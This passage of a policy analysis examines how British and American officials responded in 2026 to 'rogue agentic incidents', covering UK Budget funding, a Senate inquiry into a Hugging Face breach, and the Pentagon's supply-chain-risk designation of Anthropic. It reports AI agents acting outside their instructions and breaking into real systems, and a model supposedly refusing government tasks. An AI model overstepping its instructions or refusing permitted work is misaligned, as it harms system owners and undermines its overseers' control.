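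According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the Budget later that month included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate "rogue agentic incidents", another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £165 million for biosecurity and £154 million for cyber defences. Only the £40 million is specifically for agents that act outside their instructions, although the institute may spend part of its new money on them too. The government thus recognised a danger that involves no hostile state, but gave far more money to dangers its agencies already knew, as the second prediction would suggest. The comparison is rough because a laboratory for biological threats probably costs more than a team of investigators.

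Events seem to explain the new unit better than vocabulary does. Advocates had described loss of control to British officials since at least 2023, but the government announced a unit for it only after agents had broken into real systems. The earlier work was still useful because it meant officials had an institute that could explain what had happened, and one of the incidents was the institute's own. Misalignment was not the only concern that autumn. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that days before the Budget, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Anyone could misuse those flaws, so some of the money would probably have come even without concern about misalignment.

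The word "rogue" may have helped officials accept the diagnosis by giving them someone to blame. A rogue agent resembles a rogue officer, and security services know how to investigate rogue officers. But the word draws attention away from the company that trained the agent and the people who left its network open. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable called it "a dangerous way of deflecting blame", according to TechRadar. An investigator who treats the agent as the culprit may stop after containing it, without asking how its training produced the behaviour.

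### How American officials responded

The response in Washington was split between scrutiny of the companies and reluctance to slow them down. Senator Hawley, who had co-sponsored the 2025 bill that named loss of control, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

The House committee voted on the programme for tracking AI incidents in the armed forces in June, before the breach, so the programme did not originate as a response to it. The incidents may have made the programme easier to defend.

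The White House preferred its September accord with industry to regulation. According to TechRadar, the administration believes that slowing development would hand the lead to China, which it will not accept. Competition with China thus remained its argument against regulation, even though the danger came from American companies' own models and nobody suggested that China had caused it.

Congress moved faster on chip controls, where there was an alleged spy, than on AI agents that exceed their instructions. Four months after the Hugging Face breach, it had passed no law about such agents. This is consistent with the idea that dangers are easier to legislate against when they involve an adversary, though the chip bills also had a head start.

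In May, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding and repairing security flaws. In November he described Anthropic itself as a danger to the military's supply chain, citing the company's terms of service rather than what Mythos 5 had done in the British institute's tests. An argument about model conduct would also have applied to OpenAI, which still supplied the Pentagon.

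### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed over how the military could use Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic rejected Defense Secretary Hegseth's demand to remove the limits.

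In March the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The label allows the government to bar military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The government issued designations under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public statements, finding a "desire to make a public example" of it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

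Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael arguing for the Pentagon that its suppliers are largely weapons developers, so an AI model whose terms forbid weapons development is of little use to them. He described the restrictions as also covering battlefield management, which goes beyond the two limits Anthropic had named. A democratic argument like Starr's also supports his side, because a company that forbids a lawful use is deciding for an elected government which risks to accept.

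Anthropic replies that a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, and doesn't need a law written for hostile foreigners. On 13 October, it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the government apply that law to any contractor and that the Pentagon had given it no hearing before the designation. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Reuters, adds that the company still regards the decision as punishment for its statements about AI safety.

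The appeals court's reasoning matters most for diagnosis. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges accepted that Claude was "subject to manipulation" by Anthropic, because the company trained the model and could in theory send it updates. They also cited cases in which the model had supposedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved them. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version after deployment.

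The court thus accepted that training can make a model act against its user's wishes, and that this can endanger national security. But like Hegseth, who had objected to ideological "tuning", it attributed the danger to a company that might do this deliberately. A model that disobeyed because its training had unintentionally gone wrong would pose the same problem to a commander.

The ruling might help people who want officials to take that case seriously. The court rejected Anthropic's argument that the law required the government to find malice. If a supplier can be a risk without bad intentions, an official could argue that a model is a risk when its developer doesn't know what the model has learned. No court has held this, and the ruling depends on what Anthropic could do to its model.

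Different vocabulary probably would not have saved the contract. In February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defended the limit on autonomous weapons partly by saying that current models were not reliable enough for them. He was using the military's own word, "reliable", to argue for restraint, much as peace groups had used patriotism to argue against war. Hegseth wanted the restriction gone, however the company described it. The limits also concerned what people would do with Claude, so the dispute is better evidence of what a company can lose by insisting on limits than of how the Pentagon treats warnings of misalignment.

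Anthropic claims damage to its reputation and billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has confirmed. The company could absorb these losses. When it listed its shares on 19 November, it raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the value of the Pentagon contract. An evaluation group with 20 employees and one defence client would have closed in the same position.

Anthropic's size did not give it control over policy either, although Selznick's account of institutions that quietly yield to powerful outsiders might have suggested it would. The Pentagon had other suppliers. It also kept using what Anthropic had already provided for a while, including in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited by Freedom Bunker. Michael said in November that the military no longer used Claude for war or for its supply chain.

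The designation still stood in late November. On 18 November the government urged the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). A think tank allied with Trump had already asked the court to side with the Pentagon, citing, among other arguments, Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses to the world (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Anthropic had issued such warnings to argue for caution with the technology, and its opponents were now using them as a reason to distrust the company.
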